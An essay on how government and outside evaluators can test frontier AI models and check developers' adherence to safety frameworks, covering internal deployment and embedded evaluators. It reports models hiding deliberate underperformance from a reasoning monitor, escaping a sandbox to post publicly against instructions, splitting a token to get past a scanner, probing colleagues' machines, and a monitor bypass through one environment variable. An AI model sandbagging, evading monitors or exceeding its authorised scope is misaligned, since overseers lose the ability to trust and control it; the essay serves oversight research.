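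A short test is much more useful when it can check a necessary step instead of the whole task. If the step takes the model five minutes and the tester can run 50 attempts at once, 299 attempts take half an hour, compared with 120 hours for a 20-hour task. Failure on an easy step is also better evidence than failure on a hard one. A model might fail a hard task because of a small mistake or a poor scaffold, but repeated failure on an easy task suggests that it is far from having the ability. Until recently, this reasoning worked well for cyberattacks. In April 2026, UK AISI wrote that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Testers could therefore rule out those models taking over a company network without building a simulated one.

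The argument relies on the step being necessary, and testers can easily get that wrong. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint failed UK AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that the simulation required it to cross first. A real attacker might already have a way in, or get a person to do that part. UK AISI therefore said that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

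The same problem is greater for thresholds about how much a model helps people, because a person can do the step that the model can't. A model that can't read a photograph of a failed experiment may still greatly help someone who can describe it in words. The tester has to show that the intended user would also be stuck at that step.

Testers also need to check that the model isn't hiding an ability to do the easy task, and fine-tuning it on correct examples is a good way to do that.

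A safety margin is another way to make a limited test more convincing. As with proxy models, the tester adds a plausible gain to the score and compares the total with the threshold, but here the gain has to cover everything the test left out. For example, if a model solves 5% of the tasks and the threshold is 50%, a tester might add 15 percentage points for a larger token budget, 10 for a better scaffold and 10 for further training before release. The total is 40%, so the below-threshold determination stands. If the model had solved 20% of the tasks, the total would have been 55%, and the test would not have supported that determination.

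These allowances are judgements, and adding them together may be wrong, because a better scaffold may also help a model use extra tokens. But a tester who writes them down gives other people something specific to dispute. The tester should also allow for improvements after release. Even if a model's weights stay the same, scaffolds may get better and tokens cheaper, so a narrow margin at launch could disappear within months.

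### Whether this still works for the models of 2026

Easy tasks can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails them, and the best models of 2026 pass most of the easy tasks testers have. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on UK AISI's expert-level cyber challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. OpenAI retired two tests it had used for its High cyber threshold because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. It is considering retiring two of its four High biology tests for the same reason. According to UK AISI, models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

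When a model passes an easy test, the developer loses its simplest argument that the model is below a threshold and has to find a harder task that the model fails. Passing doesn't prove that the model is over the threshold, because a model can answer every question about laboratory methods and still be unable to guide someone through making a weapon.

Harder tasks are worse for checking that a model is below a threshold. They usually take longer, so testers can run fewer attempts, and each attempt is more likely to run out of tokens. They may also be harder than the dangerous activity itself. A model that fails to design an entirely new virus might still help an expert make a known one more dangerous.

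It is also becoming harder to rule out that a model is hiding its abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. OpenAI then told Astra to hide that it was underperforming, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it deliberately underperforms without being told to.

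UK AISI's tests of Astra, which OpenAI published in the system card, help explain the result. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48%. Finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning should therefore reassure testers less than it would have a year earlier.

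The rule-out argument is still valid, but it now applies to fewer abilities. It remains useful for small models, models well behind the frontier, and fields where even the best models fail clear and necessary tasks. It mostly no longer works for the cyberattack abilities of frontier models.

### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

A developer can act before it has demonstrated that a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI did over Astra's cyber abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion.

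"Cannot rule out" is weaker than saying that a model is over the threshold, but it was enough for the company to tighten its security controls and pause internal work with Astra that didn't meet them. This was sensible, because a developer that waits for proof that a model is dangerous leaves it under weaker controls in the meantime.

The proof came within 25 days, when OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Because Astra might have remembered answers to ExploitBench, the company had built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

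OpenAI's staff then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. They gave it a goal and ordinary research tools and supervised it for safety, but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

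The decision still required judgement, because Astra arguably met neither of the threshold's two definitions in full. The first is developing attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described detailed demonstrations on only two. The second, carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general goal, fits the evidence better. But two successes on real products are much stronger evidence than any benchmark score, and wrongly placing a model above the threshold leads to stronger safeguards.

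The outside test results in the system card's section on cyber capability come from Irregular. Astra solved 63% of Irregular's easy challenges on real software and hardware (GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%), 30% of the medium ones (up from 15%) and 39% of the hard ones (up from 17%). It failed all seven challenges at the hardest level, called Elite. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

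On its own, that last finding would have been weak support for a below-Critical determination, as OpenAI's demonstrations show. Seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on similar challenges, if the seven are a fair sample of them. Irregular also tested Astra without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once. The targets were different too, so nobody can tell from the published results which of these differences mattered most.

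OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies to test Astra's capabilities. UK AISI's contributions to the system card cover the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, so they don't independently confirm the cyber decision. The institute's later success with Astra on the Zero Energy network gives that decision some support.

### Findings on novel biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both found in 2026 that their models had not crossed thresholds for novel biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's finding for Astra shows how much judgement such findings can involve. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in this field if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help.

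OpenAI tested this with four harmless prediction tasks that require related skills, because asking Astra for a weapon would have been unsafe. Most of the tasks use unpublished laboratory data, which Astra can't have memorised.

| What the model predicts | Best Astra score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a harmless virus shell assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
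| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra scored below all four thresholds. The protein task gives the model about half the measurements and asks it to predict the rest. OpenAI believes a low score on this task may indicate limited Critical ability, because the task is more constrained than designing something new. The company also tested a helpful-only version on three of the tasks and used whichever score was better, so refusals are unlikely to explain those results.

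The argument is reasonable, but an expert designing a pathogen may not need to predict this particular protein, and could use specialised software for tasks the model does badly. The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and for three of the tasks it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If the threshold for the protein task had been 0.40 instead of 0.60, Astra would have reached it.

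Astra's distance from the threshold also varies by task. On the coronavirus task, it is far below the threshold and scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.43. On the protein task, it gained 0.10 over Sol, and two more gains of that size would bring it to the threshold. On the virus-shell task, it is only 0.072 short. That task gives the model 5,000 labelled examples and the tools to write and run code, so it can check its predictions as it works. A larger token budget might therefore raise its score, as it does in cyber tests.

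One test that OpenAI retired shows that a low score can be misleading. The model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, but it was not told that there was only one. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, both below the 20% or so expected from picking one at random. Astra's zero probably reflects its interpretation of the task more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that some earlier checkpoints had inferred that there was only one answer from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included the words "single_true".

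SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra and a helpful-only version, both with the classifiers off. Several of Astra's results were higher than any SecureBio had seen. Astra reproduced published biological AI models to 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also among the first models in SecureBio's tests to design plausible proteins within the limits on time and computing power. It produced the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, though SecureBio's experts doubted the method would be practical.

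Outside testers found progress on related skills that OpenAI's four tasks don't measure. Their results don't show that Astra is over the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work includes no verdict on that. The below-Critical finding is therefore plausible, but it relies more on OpenAI's choice of tasks and thresholds than on independent confirmation. To check Anthropic's finding in the same way, a reader would need to know which tasks the company used, who set the passing scores and when, how close the model came to them, and whether outside testers had a version that didn't refuse.

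## Finding out about models used only inside the company

Outside testers can check a finding that a model is below a threshold only if they know the model exists. A developer's staff and automated systems may use a model for months before its release, and some models never go on sale. This use is called internal deployment, and tests that start from a release date can miss all of it.

### What happens before testers arrive

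Suppose a developer's engineers start using a new model on 1 March, testers get it on 1 June, and customers get it on 1 July. The testers have a month, which is long by recent standards, but the engineers have used the model for 92 days by the time testing starts. In those days the model may have written code for the company's own systems, run experiments, or produced training data for its successor. If the company decides in May not to release the model, the testers may never see it.

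Some of the dangers that safety frameworks address exist even if a model is never released. A thief can take a model's weights as soon as they exist, and an agent with access to the company's computers can do damage there or find a way onto the internet. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. OpenAI now accepts part of this argument, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

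Staff may also use a model in ways a release test doesn't cover, such as leaving it to work alone for days. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test.

The US government's early access has the same gap. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains, this access comes before a release to trusted partners, so it never happens for a model that stays inside the company. The examples OpenAI gave in 2025 of its work with CAISI and UK AISI mostly concerned products for customers.

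### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for systems that reach its High capability threshold, and also during development for those that reach Critical. OpenAI applied the stricter rule to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, noting that the danger of a model taking unauthorised actions "applies to both internal development and external deployment".

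When OpenAI must have safeguards in place for a High model depends largely on what "deploys" means. OpenAI's staff often write "internal deployment" for their own use of a model, and the full text of the April 2025 framework can cover significant internal-only agents if they are a substantial advance in capability. Someone judging adherence can therefore reasonably expect OpenAI to have High safeguards in place before its staff start using such an agent. If the model is only a small advance, OpenAI can more plausibly argue that the duty begins at release.

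Google DeepMind addressed internal use more directly in September 2025. It said it would extend its reviews of safety cases, the arguments that a model's risks are acceptable, to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies on periodic risk reports. The August 2026 report has sections on automated research and on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and both dangers can arise before a customer has used the model. METR published reviews of those two sections in October and November.

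A developer's duties under a threshold usually start when it recognises that a model has reached the threshold, which may be later than when the model actually reached it. OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. If an earlier checkpoint had already been at that level in June, staff would have worked with it for two months without the required safeguards, and OpenAI could still say that it had acted as soon as it knew. Nothing public suggests that this happened, but outsiders would need the dates of the checkpoints and of the tests on them to rule it out.

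Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened next. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many of the internal workloads OpenAI paused stayed on hold until staff moved them to better-protected systems. Testing the finished model would not show whether a particular workload had stopped on time.

In August OpenAI also said it needed an approach that goes beyond its current framework. Anyone checking its conduct should therefore find out which version of the framework was in force when staff first used the model.

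### Three OpenAI models

In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. On 20 July, it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused staff access to the model after several incidents.

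One incident took place during an internal test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

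In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token. The model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running, so the scanner never read the whole token. The model openly described this in its comments to the user.

OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught this behaviour. The company built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then restored limited staff access. OpenAI published its account several weeks later, so the public learned about the pause after it was over. OpenAI did not mention any government tester.

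The second model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that the company had dropped the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, so the public learned of the decision through the press. Staff could still have used the model internally, but the reports left open whether they did. UK AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but those results can't show how OpenAI handled the shelved model.

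The third model had already produced a large amount of research when OpenAI described its output. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model, which it had not released. The company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was also based on the model's work. The public could learn something about the model's mathematical ability from the manuscripts, but very little about which company systems it could reach or where OpenAI placed it on the framework's thresholds.

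No government institute appears to have said publicly that it had access to any of these three models before OpenAI's announcements or the press reports. This is only moderate evidence that none had access. CAISI evaluates unreleased models and no longer publishes its research, so it could have tested one of them without outsiders hearing about it.

### What testers could ask for

An institute could close much of this gap with a few standing requests that don't depend on a release.

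| Request | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of models above an agreed capability level | Models that no outside test has covered | Whether the list is complete |
| Date of first internal use | How long staff used a model before its tests and safeguards were ready | How widely they used it |
| Notice when a model approaches a threshold | Whether the developer acted early enough | Abilities the developer underestimated |
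| Checkpoints during training | When an ability or a bad habit appeared | How staff used the model |
| Logs of internal incidents | How the model behaves in real work, and how the company responded | Incidents that nobody noticed |

The government and the developer would have to agree on which models to list, since a developer saves too many checkpoints to report them all. One workable rule would be to list any model that scores higher than the developer's best public model on a fixed set of tests, plus any model that helps to train or evaluate others.

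Testers can partly check the list against other records. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to staff and to records of computing use and governance. If a company used 100 units of computing power for training in one quarter and the listed models account for 85, the testers can ask about the other 15. Many small experiments may account for the difference, but a large unlisted model would be hard to hide from someone who could read the records and interview the engineers.

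Dates take little effort to provide and are useful for judging adherence. If staff started using a High agent on 3 April and the company approved its safeguards on 20 April, testers can ask about the 17-day gap, which they couldn't find by testing the model, however long they had it.

In August, OpenAI announced its concern about Astra one day after forming it, which shows that early notice is possible. Ideally, an institute would hear sooner, for instance when a model comes within 10 percentage points of the score that indicates a threshold. It could then reserve staff and prepare tests while the developer can still change its plans.

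Testers can investigate more thoroughly if they have access during training. In what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment, its staff would examine intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that testing only the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works towards aims its developer did not intend. Earlier joint work gives some support to this. Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader wanted over what the user had asked for. A tester who sees only the final model can't observe this trend.

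Incident logs are probably the most informative item and the hardest to use. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

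Testers should get the logs rather than a summary, because a summary reflects the developer's view of what was serious. When OpenAI tried its new monitor on the long-horizon model, OpenAI judged every action the monitor missed to be of low severity. An outside tester might have judged one of these cases differently: the model explored other computers under its user's account and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees.

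### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law on internal use. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must include how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't require them to send the summaries to UK AISI or CAISI, and the state doesn't have to release them under its public records law.

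Developers must publish a report on each new model when they make it available to others. A model that only employees use may therefore appear only in the confidential summaries.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can also seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to comply with its own published framework. The state first has to find out about the violation, and the law doesn't give the emergency office its own testers inside the companies.

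Developers must separately report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This definition leaves developers considerable room for judgment. In the split-token case, the long-horizon model defeated a control but told its user what it was doing, and the company would initially decide whether the risk was great enough to report.

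The state may learn more through litigation. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is still an allegation. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records that the company would not share in voluntary testing.

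The EU's rules depend more heavily on release. A company that signs the Code of Practice sends the EU's AI Office a report when it puts a model on the European market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The AI Office can therefore learn about months of internal use, but only afterwards. Signatories also commit to lighter tests at set points during development. For models that never reach the market, the preamble to the EU's AI Act excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

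### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators could follow a model from training onwards and talk to the people who use it.

METR, an outside group, had already done some work of this kind. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report.

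Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, has stronger terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about its risks, incidents or practices, and METR can object to a redaction in public. Those practices could include whether Anthropic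 followed its framework, so this is probably the closest any outside group has come to being able to check that from the inside.

A month later, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. More detail is public about the terms of the other two projects.

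| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Whether models work covertly against OpenAI's intentions, including during internal use | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access to unreleased models | Selected models and training checkpoints | At least one internal-only model |
| Main limit on publishing | Facts from staff interviews need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |

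The last limit removes the part of Transluce's work that would tell the public most about internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may therefore learn of a serious problem with an internal model that government testers and the public won't know about unless OpenAI tells them. Transluce can publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

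Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers internal deployment more fully, and Apollo can explain its limits publicly. If OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal, which at least shows readers where evidence is missing.

The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't access the company's Slack, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, made similar criticisms.

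The published terms support most of this. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presented the projects as a first phase and plans to give Transluce information in early 2027 about how test results affect release decisions. That information would be more relevant to adherence.

Even narrow access can reveal problems that a company's own staff missed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. In July, OpenAI had cited its improved monitoring as a reason to restore staff access to the long-horizon model. METR's test and OpenAI's replay of old incidents may not have covered exactly the same system, but METR's result is a good reason not to rely on the replay alone.

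### Secrecy, security and cost

The developers' main objection is that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes measures under discussion, such as having the company's employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, the rewards a developer used in training may explain why its model cheats, and may also be what a competitor would most like to copy.

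This is a strong objection to handing over training data, but a weak one to providing dates or a list of models under code names. Anthropic lets METR staff examine risks and incidents while withholding its model architecture and customer data. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, and using AI to summarise documents that outsiders may not read. The AI agents' performance in the Hugging Face investigation is a reason for testers to be cautious about relying on such summaries.

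Developers can also point to security problems among evaluators. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the highest of which restricts information to a small internal group. A government list of the most capable unreleased models would attract spies. The institute could reduce that risk by reading the list at the developer's offices and keeping only the entries it needs to follow up.

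A developer should already have the dates and the list, because it can't apply its framework to a model without knowing that staff are using it. Providing checkpoints and logs takes more work. OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computing and providing devices and desks, a modest expense for a company of its size, but one that grows if each institute and evaluator asks for the same things separately.

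The governments may find the cost harder to bear. CAISI's annual allocation is roughly a seventh of the $71 million or so in commitments that METR raised in six months, so CAISI may not have enough staff to read thousands of internal transcripts. It could rely partly on the embedded evaluators, who will already have read them, if the developers agreed to send the institutes the unredacted reports they send to their boards.

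## Sorting the adherence questions that testing can and cannot answer

Testers could work with a model for a year without learning when the company's staff first used it, though a date in the company's records can show this. Other questions about adherence need only a few more days of testing. Testers can usually tell the two kinds of question apart before they negotiate access, by imagining one world in which the company adhered and another in which it did not.

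Testers cannot determine whether a developer kept a particular commitment by testing its model if they would receive the same model, and it would produce the same outputs, either way.

For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold. Suppose testers receive such a model on 1 June. The developer may have had the safeguards running since March, or it may have switched them on the night before. The testers would find the same working safeguards either way. Another month with the model would not help them tell which happened, but they could find out in minutes from a genuine configuration log.

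### The argument in steps

1. A test result depends only on what the testers receive and what they do with it.
2. A developer can break some commitments without changing anything the testers receive.
3. For those commitments, every possible result is equally likely whether or not the developer kept its word.
4. A result is evidence of a breach only if it is more likely after a breach than without one.
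5. So no result of a model test is evidence about a breach of those commitments.

"What the testers receive" covers the model, its safeguards and the interface, for however long they have them and at whatever depth. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{broken} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{broken})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{kept})} \times \frac{P(\text{broken})}{P(\text{kept})}$$

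When the result is equally likely in both worlds, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the testers' odds should not change.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw of this kind. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on) made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone questioning the same model through an outside interface would have had no reason to suspect it.

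### When a breach changes the model

The second premise often holds only in part. Suppose a framework requires a safety review before release and the company skips it. If such reviews lead to changes in one release in ten, skipping one changes the released model one time in ten. In those cases, testers might notice the flaw the reviewers would have caught.

Let $b$ be the chance of a breach before testing, $r$ the share of breaches that change what the testers receive, and $c$ the chance that they notice the change. If they notice nothing, and never mistake an ordinary flaw for a breach, the remaining chance of a breach is

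$$\frac{b(1-rc)}{b(1-rc) + (1-b)}$$

With $b$ at 20% and $r$ at 10%, testers who notice 60% of the changes can lower the chance of a breach to 19%, and perfect testers could lower it only to 18%. If every breach changed the model, noticing 60% of the changes would lower the chance to 9%. Real testers would do worse than these figures, because a flaw can also remain after a review that took place.

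Some breaches always change the model, and the argument doesn't apply to them. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, to keep models from learning to evade monitors that read it. A developer that ignored this advice would almost certainly end up with different weights, so testers could in principle detect the difference. But nobody seems to have a reliable way to do this yet, and an inspector could find out much sooner by reading the grader's code. So even when the two-worlds comparison shows that a model test could work, another kind of check may be better.

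Besides what they learn from the model, testers know whether the developer asked them to test it and what day they got access. That may be nearly all they need to judge whether the developer kept a commitment to arrange outside testing before release.

### How to sort a commitment

1. Rewrite the commitment as a statement that is either true or false, with a date and the name of whoever has to act.
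2. Describe the most likely way of breaking it, which is usually haste or neglect rather than an elaborate fraud.
3. List what the testers would receive in each world.
4. If the lists match, plan to use records, interviews or inspection.
5. If they differ, work out what would reveal the difference: the access already agreed, more days, another version or setting, or deeper access.
6. Note whether a result could prove a breach, support a claim of adherence, or both.

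In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest translating a framework into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can find to be in place or missing. They also separate compliance, meaning whether a company did what its framework requires, from adequacy, meaning whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk. A promise of "sufficient" safeguards mixes the two, and nobody can sort it until someone defines "sufficient".

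Testing a model can't show whether OpenAI follows its rule for alerts about its internal models. Help Net Security reported in August that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An activity still running well over an hour after the concern arose would breach the rule. The alert log would show the breach, but the model that testers examine would be unchanged.

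Other wording is harder to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from there to release. But it says only that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could release a model without consulting the group and still comply with that sentence, so a reviewer would first have to find out whether the framework itself is stricter.

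### Eleven commitments

Most of the commitments below paraphrase promises by two developers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the promises on outside testing and protecting the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains those on classifiers, approval, staff reports and internal models. The jailbreak row is an invented example of a measurable promise.

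| Commitment | What a breach would change for the testers | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask government agencies to test the model before release | They get no request, or get it too late | Now |
| Screen dangerous biology requests with classifiers | Requests get through on an ordinary account | Now |
| Use lighter safeguards only if the model can't complete a long cyberattack | The model succeeds in some long runs | More time |
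| Make a universal jailbreak take experts at least 40 hours | They find one sooner | More time |
| Use lighter safeguards only if the model lacks a dangerous ability that its refusals could hide | A helpful-only or fine-tuned copy shows the ability | Another setting or deeper access |
| Keep classifiers at least as robust as the company's first ones | Attacks that failed against the old classifiers work on the new ones | Another version |
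| Finish the company's own tests before release | Usually nothing | Records |
| Have named officers approve the release | Usually nothing | Records and interviews |
| Investigate staff reports of non-compliance promptly | Usually nothing | Records and interviews |
| Encrypt the weights and restrict access to them | Nothing | Inspection |
| Analyse the risks of internal models within a set time | Nothing in the models they receive | Records and interviews |

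The first six answers can be conclusive in only one direction. In the row on long cyberattacks, for example, one successful attack proves a breach, but failed attempts can't prove adherence.

The comparison in the row on old classifiers takes some planning. Testers have to run the same attacks against both sets of classifiers, so the developer has to keep the old set working.

### What reviewers would look for in the records

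To check who approved a release, a reviewer needs the signed decision, its date and the documents the signatories had read. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a risk report. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create. The reviewer would therefore have to read the case for going ahead to know who had to sign.

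Asking whether a company heeded internal warnings means asking both whether it handled them as it had committed to and whether it judged them well. Anthropic commits to investigating staff reports of non-compliance promptly, taking corrective action if a report proves correct, documenting what it found and updating the board every quarter. A reviewer can sample these reports and trace each one from receipt to the board papers. But managers who investigated a warning, rejected it in good faith and later turned out to be wrong would have kept this commitment, so criticism of their judgement belongs in a review of adequacy.

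The files will also lack warnings that nobody submitted. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship as an obstacle to a review, but they also cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not raised with senior management. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who work on site to hear more in informal conversation than through official channels.

Deep access to a model doesn't help a tester judge how secure its weights are against theft. Even a tester with a complete copy of the weights couldn't tell from the file who else had one. An inspector would instead check which accounts can read the weights and where the company keeps the encryption keys, and might hire specialists to try to break in. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company's security by its public interface, because its training systems and internal storage may be much more exposed.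 They note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose certain risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed. The reviewer needs the date of that determination and should ask the staff who ran the tests when they first suspected the risks were greater.

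A government institute may not have to do all this itself. Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review, roughly once a year, of its compliance with the policy's main procedures. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois bill SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its section on safety frameworks. An institute that obtained such a review could concentrate on the model, where its own staff have the advantage.

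### Tests as indirect evidence

Tests can expose bad procedure indirectly. Testers who repeat a company's published tests, for instance, may get very different scores. The company may have tested a different version, overlooked a broken tool, chosen a favourable run or lied. The testers would need version records and transcripts to find out which.

No institute appears to have published a contradiction of this kind. The closest public case is probably o1. Outsiders noticed that the scores in OpenAI's system card looked oddly low and asked which checkpoint had been tested. OpenAI then disclosed, from its own records, which checkpoint it had used for each test.

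Testers should report any results that contradict a company's published scores. Matching results are much weaker evidence about whether the company followed its testing procedure, because a company that ran honest tests a week after release would publish the same scores as one that ran them a week before.

### Repeated and unannounced checks

Charnock and colleagues list assessments at a time of the evaluator's choosing as one option for timing. Suppose a company leaves an unprotected copy of a model's weights on a server on 10% of days, scattered at random. An inspector who makes 12 unannounced visits, and would notice the copy each time it was there, has a 72% chance of catching the company at least once:

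$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72$$

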